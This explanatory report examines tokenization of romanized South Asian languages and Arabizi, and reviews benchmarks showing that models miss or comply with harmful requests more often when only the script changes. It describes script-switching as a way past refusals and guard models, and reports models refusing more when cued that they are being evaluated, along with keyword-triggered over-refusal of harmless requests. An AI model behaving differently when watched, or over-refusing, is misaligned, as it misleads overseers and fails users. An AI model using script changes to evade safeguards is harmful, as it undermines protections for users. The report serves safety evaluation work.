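# Tokenization of nonstandard scripts and the generalization of safety training

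## What are nonstandard scripts, and what does a tokenizer do with them?

Informal romanization means typing a language in Latin letters instead of its native script, the one its books and newspapers normally use, and spelling each word more or less as it sounds. Many speakers of Hindi, Urdu, Bangla and Arabic write this way in text messages, on social media and to chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Before text reaches the model, a smaller program called the tokenizer cuts it into units from a fixed list. The model receives these units, called tokens, rather than individual letters. The tokenizer cuts a Hindi word in Latin letters differently from the same word in Devanagari, the native script of Hindi.

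Most of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests is in English and a handful of other widely used languages. A model that refuses a harmful request written in Devanagari may not refuse the same request written in Latin letters. If that happens, the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause, though not the only one.

### Writing by ear

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, and its name fuses the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English". The numerals stand for sounds that English and French lack. For example, 3 stands for ع, which looks like its mirror image, and 7 stands for ح. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) traces the system to early phones, which supported Arabic script badly. Phones have long supported the script well, but people still write Arabizi. In the paper's survey of 189 Arabic speakers in the summer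 of 2025, the most common reasons for using Arabizi were that it is faster to type, avoids switching keyboards when a sentence mixes languages, and suits informal chat. A few respondents mentioned relatives abroad and others who cannot read Arabic script. More respondents had reduced their use of Arabizi since their first years of texting than had increased it, and ten of the Egyptians had stopped. Because the survey spread through social media and research mailing lists, it is better evidence of why people use Arabizi than of how many do.

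Roman Urdu doesn't use the numerals. The word عورت, "woman", is written *aurat*, which drops the initial letter ع that a formal system would mark with an apostrophe or a special character. Conversational Urdu and Hindi are similar enough that a reader of either can usually follow the other in Latin letters, although their usual scripts look nothing alike.

The usual explanation for romanized Hindi is that Devanagari is hard to type, but this can't be the only reason people romanize. Devanagari has 47 base letters, plus vowel marks and joined consonants, and Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* that fitting all of these onto 26 keys slows typing enough to push people toward Latin letters. However, Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* that speakers of Urdu and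 Sindhi also romanize widely, although their Perso-Arabic alphabet fits a keyboard fairly easily.

South Asian languages have no standard Latin spelling in common use, unlike Chinese, whose speakers can type in pinyin. People spell words roughly as they hear them, and the results vary with region, the conventions each writer has picked up and personal habit. Roark and colleagues cite a single blog's comment thread in which the Hindi word for corruption, भ्रष्टाचार, was spelled *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. Latin spellings can also differ where the native spelling stays the same. The syllable सं becomes *sam* in *sampurn* and *san* in *sanskrit*, because the consonant that follows changes how people pronounce it.

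To collect such spellings, Roark and colleagues showed native speakers words in native script and asked how they would write each one in Latin letters, then whether they could think of any other way. The resulting lexicon, part of the Dakshina dataset, has an average of 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi, 3.8 for Bangla and 4.2 for Urdu. The differences between languages deserve some caution because some annotators volunteered more alternatives than others.

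Arabizi spelling varies widely. Keleg and colleagues report an earlier count of 69 spellings of *inshallah* in a collection of Algerian comments. Much of the variation comes from vowels. Arabic script usually omits short vowels, while Arabizi writers may include all, some or none of them, so "my love" appears as *7abibi*, *7bibi*, *7abebe* or *7bbi*. Arabizi can also merge words that Arabic script keeps apart, such as "airport" and "rain", which can both be written *matar*. Still, the spelling is not random. The same Algerian writers preferred *ch* to *sh* for the sound at the start of "ship" by roughly ten to one, as one might expect where French is the main European language.

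### What romanization is not

Transliteration means rewriting words in another script without translating them. Scholars have formal systems for it, such as the Buckwalter scheme for Arabic, which pairs each Arabic letter with exactly one Latin character so that a computer can convert the text back without loss. The International Alphabet of Sanskrit Transliteration does a similar job for Devanagari, but it uses accents and dots that few people type on a phone. When Gharami and colleagues built a training set, rules based on this alphabet gave them 1.66 million clean pairs of Hindi sentences, but none of the dropped vowels and improvised spellings of real messages, so they had a language model imitate casual typists to produce another 150,000 pairs. An experimenter who romanizes harmful prompts by machine for a safety test may likewise leave out most of the irregularities of real typing.

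Romanized Hindi, such as *Aap kaise hain* ("how are you"), uses Latin letters, but its vocabulary and grammar are entirely Hindi, as Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap*. Code-mixing means using words from two languages in one sentence. A writer can romanize without code-mixing, or the reverse. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) treats native script, romanized and code-mixed Bangla as three written forms of the same sentence. The researchers made the code-mixed form by swapping roughly 40% of the words for English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

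Real messages often combine several languages, an unexpected script and informal spelling. An expectant mother in India asked a health service, *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, meaning "in the 8th month, what should or should not be done". The language is Hindi, the letters are Latin, *month* is English, and the spelling is loose even for romanized Hindi, with *krna* for *karna* and *ni* for *nahin*. If a model handles this message worse than a tidy English one, the cause could be the language, the script or the spelling, and an experiment can only separate them by changing one at a time. Comparing English with Hindi tests the language, comparing Devanagari with a careful romanization of the same sentence tests the script, and comparing that romanization with *krna chaiye* tests the spelling. Studies of multilingual safety often make only the comparison between languages.

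### How common it is

That message comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), the best available evidence on how common romanized text is. Khullar, Desai and colleagues worked with a nonprofit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care over WhatsApp in India. The corpus covers about 133,000 conversations in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Romanized text made up 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones.

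The share of messages written in Latin letters varies a good deal between languages. In the sample of 3,153 messages that Khullar and colleagues drew for their experiments, 702 of 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters, as were 227 of 356 in Punjabi, 210 of 463 in Kannada and 87 of 212 in Nepali. Marathi shares its script with Hindi, but only 165 of its 418 messages were in Latin letters, so a language's script alone does not determine how often people switch to Latin letters. These messages also come from one service on one messaging app, and someone drafting a legal letter with a chatbot may well type differently.

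Older social media figures also suggest that Hindi speakers write mostly in Latin script. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin script and 3% in Devanagari. That study looked at content mixing Hindi and English, which probably raised the Latin share. They also cite a 2024 study of Indian Twitter users, in which the share preferring mixed Hindi and English rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020, though this measures code-mixing, not script. The WhatsApp corpus is valuable because its users were asking for help. Standard tests of multilingual ability barely cover the way these users write. Sharma and colleagues list three widely used question-answering benchmarks, XQuAD, IndicQA and MLQA, that contain no romanized text.

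### From letters to bytes

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard gives each character a unique number called a code point. Latin *p* is 112, and Devanagari प ("pa") is 2346. A single shape on the screen may consist of several code points. Devanagari is an abugida, a script in which each consonant has a built-in vowel that an added mark can change or silence. Roark and colleagues show that the cluster *skri* in the Hindi word for Sanskrit, which appears as one joined shape, consists of four code points: a consonant, a mark that silences its vowel, another consonant and a vowel sign.

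A second standard, UTF-8, turns code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Basic Latin letters take one byte each, Arabic letters take two, and Devanagari and Bangla characters take three. The Hindi word for water, पानी, has four code points (प, the sign for a long *a*, न, and the sign for a long *i*), so it takes twelve bytes. In Latin letters, people write it *pani* or *paani*, which take four and five bytes.

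A model could read the bytes directly, and a few do. Most use a tokenizer to make the sequence shorter.

### How byte-pair encoding builds its tokens

The most common tokenization method, byte-pair encoding, began as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Neural translation systems of the time typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words. For a word outside it, earlier systems fell back on a dictionary, which works badly when one word corresponds to several in the other language. Byte-pair encoding instead splits every word of the training text into single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single symbols,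 while rare ones stay split into several. The finished tokenizer is little more than a list of these merges in the order the procedure learned them.

The tokenizer splits a new word into characters and applies the merges in order. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four training words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merges build *low* and the ending *er*. The word *lower* was not in the training text, but the merges split it into *low* and *er*, which both have meaning.

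The method works best in cases like this because English spells the shared parts of related words alike and the tokenizer has seen plenty of English. Sennrich and colleagues had already noticed a problem with using two scripts. If English and Russian each get their own merges, the same name may be split differently in each, which makes it harder for the model to learn that the pieces correspond. To avoid this, they converted the Russian words to Latin letters by a standard scheme, learned the merges for both languages together, and converted the results back to Cyrillic. This workaround requires a standard scheme for converting between the scripts.

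Later tokenizers, starting with the one for OpenAI's GPT-2, begin from bytes instead of characters. Text in any script can be represented as bytes, so no input is unknown. The tokenizer falls back on single bytes when it has learned no merges that apply, and which merges it learns depends on its training text.

### One word in three spellings

This example uses an invented tokenizer, trained mostly on English, with just nine merges. The bytes of characters outside the Latin alphabet appear in hexadecimal, so the letter प is the three bytes E0, A4 and AA.

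| Order | Pair | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | er |
| 2 | a + t | at |
| 3 | a + n | an |
| 4 | w + at | wat |
| 5 | wat + er | water |
| 6 | p + an | pan |
| 7 | p + a | pa |
| 8 | E0 + A4 | E0A4 |
| 9 | E0A4 + BE | E0A4BE (the sign for long *a*) |

The English word *water* starts as five letters. Merge 1 joins *e* and *r*, merge 2 joins *a* and *t*, and merges 4 and 5 complete the word. With *pani*, merge 3 makes *an*, merge 6 makes *pan*, and *i* is left over. In *paani*, merge 3 still makes *an*, but the extra *a* separates it from the *p*, so merge 6 never applies and merge 7 makes *pa*. For पानी, the tokenizer can only join the two bytes that begin each Devanagari consonant, and it has a token for one vowel sign. Everything else stays in single bytes.

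| Written form | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| water | water | 1 |
| पानी | E0A4, AA, E0A4BE, E0A4, A8, E0, A5, 80 | 8 |
| pani | pan, i | 2 |
| paani | pa, an, i | 3 |

Researchers use the term fragmentation for splitting a word into many short tokens, each with little meaning of its own. The Devanagari row is a severe case, since most of its tokens are not even whole characters, but it is realistic. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers, reports that GPT-2's tokenizer averages 7.5 tokens per Hindi word, though newer tokenizers need far fewer.

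The romanized rows have a different problem. They have few tokens, but those tokens are familiar from English, where *pan*, for example, is a piece of cookware. The two spellings of the same Hindi word share only the token *i*, and neither shares any tokens with the Devanagari. A model turns each token into a list of numbers learned in training, and nothing in its input indicates that these three sequences are the same word. It has to learn that from text in which the forms appear in similar contexts. So a word can be split into few tokens and still be unfamiliar to the model. Anyone who blames "tokenization" for a failure has to make clear whether they mean the number of tokens or their familiarity.

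### Cuts before the first merge

More Devanagari in the training text would give the invented tokenizer more merges, and पानी would soon shrink to four tokens, one per character. Whether it can shrink further depends on an earlier step, pre-tokenization, which splits the text into chunks before merging begins. This step keeps the tokenizer from wasting a vocabulary slot on a phrase like "the cat". GPT-2's version treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode classifies Devanagari vowel signs as marks, not letters.

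Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) show in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks, whatever the size of the vocabulary, because merges only join neighbors within a chunk. GPT-2's rule cuts पानी into four chunks, so the word always takes at least four tokens. Regmi and colleagues discovered this limit while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali, another language written in Devanagari. They kept adding Nepali text to reduce the token count, with no effect. In a later controlled experiment, raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the count by 1.7%. With a rule that accepts marks as parts of words, the same increase changed it by 33.9%.

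The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o already has this fix, and SentencePiece, another common family of tokenizers, does not need it because it never split on letters. But Regmi and colleagues classified 1,345 of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of them.

These cuts don't occur in Latin script, where vowels are letters, or in everyday Arabic, which omits the vowel marks. Romanizing Hindi or Bangla can therefore remove one cause of fragmentation even as it introduces unstandardized spelling, so it isn't safe to assume that the romanized form is always more fragmented.

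### Counting tokens

The standard measure of how finely a tokenizer cuts is fertility:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

In the invented example the Hindi word has a fertility of 8 in Devanagari, 2 as *pani* and 3 as *paani*. The alternative is to divide by characters:

tokens per character = number of tokens ÷ number of characters

With code points as the characters, *water* scores 0.2, पानी scores 2.0, *pani* 0.5 and *paani* 0.6.

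Researchers need the second measure because words are usually counted by splitting text at spaces, and Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words. Studies handle this differently. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for such scripts and give tokens per 100 characters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports tokens per character for all of its languages, after checking that the per-word figure leads to the same result in the 26 languages that have one. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) divides total tokens by total words but counts characters for Chinese. *Tokka-Bench* counts characters for Thai as well, so one tokenizer has a "fertility" of 0.37 there. That number is not comparable to a figure of 1.3 for English, which is measured per word.

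Languages written with spaces can also need many tokens per word. Tamil, Malayalam and Turkish pack into one word what English spreads over several. *VerChol* (2026), which proposes a grammar-based tokenizer, gives the usual range for languages of this type as 2 to 16 tokens per word, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for English. The difference is partly due to bad tokenization and partly because each word contains more information.

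For comparing two scripts of one language, though, tokens per word is a better measure than tokens per character, because romanizing a sentence changes its number of characters but not its number of words. In Kabir and colleagues' test set, the average Bangla prompt has 23.6 words in every written form, but 148.7 characters in Bangla script and 161.2 in Latin letters. Counting tokens per character would make the romanized version look more efficiently tokenized just because it is longer.

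Fertility is also an average, so it doesn't show how individual words are split. A tokenizer that keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into many pieces can have the same fertility as one that splits every word in two. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that fertility cannot distinguish splits justified by grammar from those caused by a shortage of vocabulary. How individual words are split could matter more for safety than the average does, because whether a model recognizes a harmful request may depend on one or two words.

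### Where refusal comes from

A model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches it to refuse the first and answer the second. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, describe two main approaches. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects requests with model answers, including refusals, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. The quantity to minimize is

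loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the request, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on are the tokens of the desired answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A third approach, preference optimization, works from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used it to train refusal in European languages and found that training in English alone did not make the other languages safe.

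In all of these, the request *x* is a sequence of tokens. The developer wants the model to learn "refuse when the intent is harmful", but the loss only rewards refusing when sequences like these arrive, so a model can minimize it by using something cruder than intent. Liu and colleagues found signs of this. During reinforcement learning, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) kept rising between roughly the 40th and the 100th training step, although the reward had almost reached its ceiling. They conclude that sensitive words had begun to trigger refusal by themselves. "Exploit" and "vulnerability", for example, occur often in safety training data but also in ordinary questions about computer security. To find such triggers, they blanked out one token of a harmful request at a time and measured how much the probability of refusal changed.

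A model usually has safeguards beyond its own refusals. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, summarizing the *International AI Safety Report*, describes layered defenses in which filters may also check a model's inputs and outputs. Such a filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one, describes these classifiers as "becoming a standard layer" of deployment and warns that a guard that relies too heavily on keywords will block harmless users. A guard model has its own tokenizer and training data, and Kabir and colleagues note that the data come mostly from English and a few other well-resourced languages. A romanized request therefore poses the same difficulty for both the guard and the model behind it.

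All of this suggests a surface-form hypothesis, that safety training ties refusal to the tokens it used, so refusal weakens when the same meaning arrives as other tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the closest published statement of this hypothesis in *LASA*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to map many forms of expression onto a shared meaning, but safety training works on text and inherits the narrow range of languages in its data. The model can therefore understand a harmful request in a new form and fail to refuse it. Their evidence comes from languages, mainly Swahili, so it applies to scripts only by analogy. Work by Liu and colleagues on trigger words also offers limited support. A model that refuses because it sees a keyword may not refuse when the keyword is spelled differently, but they studied harmless requests that contain the keyword.

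Yang and colleagues' own results give a serious reason to doubt the hypothesis. In the models they examined, sentences with the same meaning have similar representations in the middle layers, whatever their language. If refusal draws on those layers, the particular tokens should matter little as long as the model understands them. A model that cannot understand *krna chaiye* will also answer harmless questions in romanized Hindi badly, so its failure to refuse a harmful one would reflect poor comprehension rather than a problem specific to safety training. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from a model that demonstrably understands the romanized request, refuses it in Devanagari and complies with it in Latin letters.

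## Do models detect and refuse harm less often when only the script changes?

Most of the models tested in Bangla detect and refuse harm less often when only the script changes. Kabir and colleagues gave six models the same prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters, and five of the six did significantly worse at judging the romanized versions. There is less evidence for other languages because few experiments change only the script.

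### What a fair test needs

The same prompts should appear in every written form, including native script, so that the script can change while the language stays the same. Using the same prompts also shows which individual judgments change. Suppose a model labels some prompts correctly in native script and wrongly in Latin letters, and call their number *a*. It labels others wrongly in native script and correctly in Latin letters, and their number is *b*. If script makes no difference, *a* and *b* should be about equal. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues use, measures how far apart they are:

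χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In the experiment with 2,049 prompts, Cohere's model Command A+ went from right to wrong on 12.7% of prompts when the script changed and from wrong to right on 0.7%, so *a* is about 260, *b* is about 14, and the value is close to 220. For Google's Gemma 4, the shares were 3.1% and 2.4%, which give a value of about 1.6, so there is no good evidence that romanization affected its accuracy.

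A fair test also needs harmless prompts. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that the small open model Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Such a model will refuse many harmful prompts too, but its refusals don't show that it has recognized any harm. Ordinary tasks are also a useful comparison, because romanization makes models worse at those as well. When Khullar and colleagues had models triage the health messages they had collected in India, the models performed on average 8.6% worse on romanized messages.

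The scoring has to separate refusals from failures to understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined answers that a judge had marked as not harmful, from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited difficulty with the language or produced something unusable. A safety score based only on harmful answers would count all of these as safe. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, avoids this by sorting responses into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which include misunderstandings and replies that miss the point. Moving from English to African languages mainly increased deflections, while harmful answers increased in only some models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless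 ones in native and transliterated forms, but it has the opposite problem because it counts every response except a refusal as a safety failure. A model that misreads a request therefore gets the same score as one that helps with it.

The text around the prompt should also stay the same, because models respond to signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusals of harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. In every language, all four models refused more often when a cue explicitly announced an evaluation than when it suggested ordinary use. For Gemma-3-27B in English, the refusal rate was 71.9% with the ordinary cue and 87.9% with the explicit one. The effect of language differed between models, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. With the ordinary cue, Gemma refused far more often in Kannada (93.0%) than in English,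 while Qwen3-32B refused less often in Kannada (63.8%) than in English (80.9%).

### Recognizing harm in Bangla

BanglaShield, a benchmark that Kabir and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closest to meeting these requirements. Each of its 2,049 test prompts exists in Bangla script, in romanized form and in code-mixed form. The 698 prompts labeled safe ask for nothing harmful, and the 314 labeled offensive insult or discriminate without asking for harmful help. The 538 labeled harmful ask for help that carries a low or medium risk, and the 499 labeled severe ask for help that could have grave consequences.

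Kabir and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Command A+, Llama 4 Maverick and TigerLLM, a smaller model specialized in Bangla. They first used the models as classifiers. Each model read a prompt and returned one of the four labels without answering the prompt. The most important measure for safety is the unsafe-as-safe rate:

unsafe-as-safe rate = unsafe prompts labeled safe ÷ all unsafe prompts

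"Unsafe" here covers the 1,351 offensive, harmful and severe prompts. In a second test, the models answered these prompts as a chatbot would, and judges decided whether each response was appropriate. The table gives the results of both tests as percentages.

| Model | Unsafe-as-safe, Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized | Appropriate responses, Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
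| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Mean | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 68.0 |

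On average, the models missed 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63.4% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Mixing in English, Hindi or Urdu words made little difference. The effect of script varied widely between models. Gemma 4 did about equally well in all three forms, while Command A+ missed half of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and nearly nine in ten in Latin letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best classifier in Bangla script but lost almost 19 points in Latin letters. TigerLLM lost about 20, even though it specializes in Bangla.

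Even in Bangla script, the models labeled only 12.3% of severe prompts correctly and called 34.1% of them safe. Romanization also roughly halved the share they labeled correctly. Labeling a severe prompt "harmful" is a less serious error than calling it safe, because a filter that blocks everything from "harmful" upward would still stop it. The unsafe-as-safe rate excludes such errors, and it rose with romanization for all six models.

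Models seem to choose the label "safe" when they detect nothing wrong, so these results do not show that they correctly interpreted the romanized prompts and classified them as harmless. Safe prompts make up 34.1% of the test set, but every model gave that label to between 57% and 92% of the prompts, depending on the written form. For Command A+, the share rose from 66.3% in Bangla script to 91.7% in Latin letters. When answers are scored only as safe or unsafe, Command A+ was right on 41.9% of the romanized prompts, compared with the 34.1% it would have scored by labeling everything safe. This looks more like a failure to interpret romanized Bangla than a gap in safety training. That explanation works less well for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right on 63.4% of the romanized prompts, down from 76.0% in Bangla script.

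BanglaShield's harmless controls are easy to recognize as safe. The models wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of them in any form, but 576 of the 698 are product complaints that Kabir and colleagues built from customer reviews with templates. Such complaints rarely contain words that might lead a classifier to flag them. Harder controls, such as harmless questions about poisons or weapons, would show whether a model that flags fewer harmful prompts in Latin letters also flags fewer harmless ones.

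The test also has no English version. The 47.0% rate in Bangla script may partly reflect the language, and it may also reflect the difficulty of the labels. Kabir and colleagues assigned the labels by applying fixed rules to the categories in their source datasets, and did not check each prompt. An insult that a model classifies as harmless counts as a missed unsafe prompt. These problems do not affect the comparison between scripts, because each prompt has the same label in every form.

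A language model romanized the prompts, with instructions to change only the script, and no Bangla speaker checked the results. The rise from 47.0% to 63.4% therefore reflects fairly orderly romanization rather than the spelling of real messages. Informal spelling could make the results worse, or better if models have seen more of it in training. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) treats romanized and "noisy" Bangla as two of its six categories, but according to Kabir and colleagues it does not use the same prompts in each. It does report that its filter tends to block harmless prompts in noisy or dialectal Bangla, which is a reason to expect informal spelling to cause over-refusal as well as missed harm.

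### Refusing harmful requests

A chatbot that mislabels a request may still refuse it. But Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) reported in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet handled harmful requests less safely in transliteration and Arabizi than in standard Arabic.

In BanglaShield, Kabir and colleagues tested six models' responses using a neutral system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. For offensive prompts, they counted a useful answer as appropriate. For harmful and severe prompts, the model had to refuse, redirect the user to something safe or give only information that reduces harm. The share of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% for prompts in Bangla script to 68.0% for prompts in Latin letters. All six models did worse in Latin letters, with drops ranging from 3.2 percentage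 points for Gemma 4 to 19.4 for Command A+. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini refused to write political disinformation when the request was in Bangla script but wrote it when the same request was in Latin letters.

Part of the decline came from offensive prompts, which the models should have answered usefully rather than refused. The mean share of appropriate responses to these prompts fell from 78.3% to 63.3%. Command A+ dropped from 71.0% to 25.2% and TigerLLM from 75.8% to 32.8%, which Kabir and colleagues take as a sign that these two models did not understand the prompts. The decline was smaller on the prompts that the models should have refused, at 7.7 percentage points for harmful prompts and 10.2 for severe ones.

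Even there, the harmful compliance rate, the share of these requests that the models helped with, was similar on average in Bangla script (35.8%) and Latin letters (34.0%), so many of the additional inappropriate responses were probably confused or irrelevant rather than harmful. Kabir and colleagues give examples of models answering a different question. They suspect this happens because the Latin spelling merges sounds that Bangla script keeps apart. For example, three Bangla letters all become *s*.

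Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored each response separately, and a third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided when they disagreed. The first two agreed 81.9% of the time on whether a response was appropriate. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether the tested model had complied. The appropriate response rate is therefore the more trustworthy of the two measures, but small differences in either deserve little weight.

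The effect of romanization seems to depend on where the prompts came from. Most are translations or adaptations of English prompts. For those from MultiJail, a translated dataset, appropriate responses fell from 83.3% in Bangla script to 64.0% in Latin letters. The prompts in BanglaSafe were written in Bangla, based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, and for these the rate hardly changed, from 53.9% to 53.1%. The models already did badly on them in Bangla script, so romanization had less room to lower the rate. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 63 prompts from MultiJail and 108 from BanglaSafe, but a test that relies on translated prompts may exaggerate the importance of script relative to local knowledge.

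Nawal and colleagues measured an earlier decision in Hindi and Chinese. They tested four commercial models as agents, which can use tools such as a web browser. Each model received a harmful request with the address of a relevant web page and had to decide whether to fetch the page. A model that recognizes the harm can stop at this point. The researchers gave each model the same 296 requests in native script and in formal romanization, using pinyin for Chinese and ITRANS, a scheme for typing Devanagari on a plain keyboard, for Hindi. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model fetched the page, with the English figures for comparison.

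| Model | English | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | Chinese characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 67.2 | 23.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 39.9 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 |
| Mean | 39.1 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.4 |

This is the clearest available separation of language from script. Moving from English to Hindi in Devanagari raised the mean by about 4 points, and moving from Devanagari to Latin letters raised it by another 26. For Chinese, the increases were about 5 points for the language and 30 for the script. Claude Sonnet 4 was a little more cautious in both languages than in English when the text was in the native script.

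A model that fetches a page can still refuse to give harmful help after reading it. The comparison between scripts covers only harmful requests. When Nawal and colleagues gave the same four models harmless requests in English and Igbo, the models fetched the page about 95% of the time. They evidently fetch by default, and a request they can't read may not stop them. ITRANS could be especially hard to read because it follows rules that few people use in messages, such as putting capital letters in the middle of words. Pinyin is ambiguous because many Chinese characters share a spelling. The experiment shows that script alone can weaken this check in commercial models, but everyday romanized Hindi might weaken it more or less than ITRANS does.

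### When the language changes too

Research on Urdu rarely isolates the script. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) presents the Roman Urdu Adversarial Benchmark (RUAB), which tests whether models notice signs of danger in a message. It contains 400 intents, or things a person might want to express, 100 in each of four categories: passive suicidal ideation, psychological distress, threats or intimidation, and coercion or emotional manipulation. "Passive" suicidal ideation means indirect expressions, such as a feeling of waiting rather than living. Every intent appears in English, in pure Roman Urdu and in Roman Urdu mixed with English words. Three bilingual speakers reviewed the sentences, and the researchers made the most extreme spellings more regular.

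Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each message contained a safety risk. The table shows recall, the share of risky messages that a model flags, across all four categories and then for passive suicidal ideation alone.

| Model | All, English | Mixed | Pure Roman Urdu | Suicidal ideation, English | Mixed | Pure Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
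| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Some models detected passive suicidal ideation far less often in mixed Roman Urdu than in English. In English, six of the seven models caught more than 90% of these messages. In mixed Roman Urdu, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 59% and the non-reasoning Grok caught 62%. A crisis service that uses one of these models could easily miss someone who writes this way.

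All seven models detected fewer messages about suicidal ideation in mixed Roman Urdu than in pure Roman Urdu. Romanization can't explain that difference, because both forms use Latin letters. In BanglaShield, code-mixing weakened safety far less than romanization did, but the code-mixed prompts stayed largely in Bangla script and a program chose which words to replace. Mixing languages within Latin script, as many Urdu speakers do, may be a difficulty separate from romanization.

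Jamil and Rafi's figures show higher recall in pure Roman Urdu than in English for three models: GPT-4o mini (0.80 versus 0.72), GPT-4o (0.57 versus 0.53) and the reasoning version of Grok (0.73 versus 0.72). This contradicts their statement that recall across all categories is consistently highest in English. GPT-4o mini did equally well on suicidal ideation in both forms, so its improvement came entirely from the other three categories, where its average recall rose from about 0.64 to about 0.75.

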